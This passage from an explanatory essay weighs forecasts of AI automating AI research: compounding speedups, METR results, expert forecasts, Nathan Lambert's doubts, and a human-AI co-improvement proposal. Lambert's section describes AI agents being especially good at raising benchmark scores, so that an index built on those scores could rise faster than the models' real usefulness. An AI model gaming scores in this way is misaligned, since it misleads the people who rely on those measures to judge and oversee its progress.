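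Cotra's conclusion then depends on whether the gains compound. A tenfold speedup of labour helps to find the next improvement, but progress keeps accelerating only if each further gain in capability adds enough to the speedup. The September calibration put the average gain below the level needed. METR's findings suggest that it has risen since, but don't show by how much.

### Forecasts and doubts

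Forecasts have changed quickly. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely the growth of effective training compute was to triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

By November 2026, some people expected much faster change. Mowshowitz writes that the doubled pace at Anthropic came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents develop into research agents and increasingly speed up AI research. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.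 The forecast assumes a trend at one company will continue for another year.

The forecast also assumes that AI will soon take over choosing questions and approaches, which agents still did poorly in the trials of open-ended research. It is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if the objection remained true and AI could only test human ideas faster.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, gave some of the best reasons for doubt in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*. He argued that rapid gains on benchmarks don't show that intelligence is taking off, because companies treat benchmarks as targets and pay for training data that closely resembles the tests. He also described research as a messy process in which people look through the data, develop intuitions and launch expensive runs on a hunch, while AI is best at optimising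 narrow signals such as a score.

Lambert's example came from his own work on a model called Tülu 3. A small set of training examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He argued that this discovery was lucky, so nobody could have made it by steadily improving a score. The example is less convincing if testing is very fast, because an agent that tried hundreds of datasets and measured every ability would have a good chance of stumbling on the same effect.

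He predicted a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration. METR's results count against that prediction, at least at Anthropic. But his point about benchmarks still applies to them, because the index combines the kind of scores that companies try to raise. If agents are especially good at raising scores, the index could accelerate more than the models' usefulness does.

### Improving the people as well

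If human ideas are the limit, the obvious remedy is to help people have more of them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta propose that developers make this an explicit goal by training models to work with human researchers at every stage, from coming up with ideas to running experiments, instead of aiming for models that improve themselves alone. They argue that this would be faster and safer because people would stay involved and understand more of what they were building.

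In the ten-day cycle, if working with the AI let people reach equally good ideas in one day instead of three, the maximum speedup would rise from 3.3 times to ten. People would still supply every idea, but a better AI would shorten the time they took as well as the time spent testing, so *r* would fall more slowly as testing got faster.

There is also a limit to how much AI can speed up the human part of research, because people can read and think only so fast. A model good enough to cut three days of thought to one is probably contributing some of the ideas itself. A company under competitive pressure would also be tempted to leave the person out once the delay outweighed the value of their judgement.
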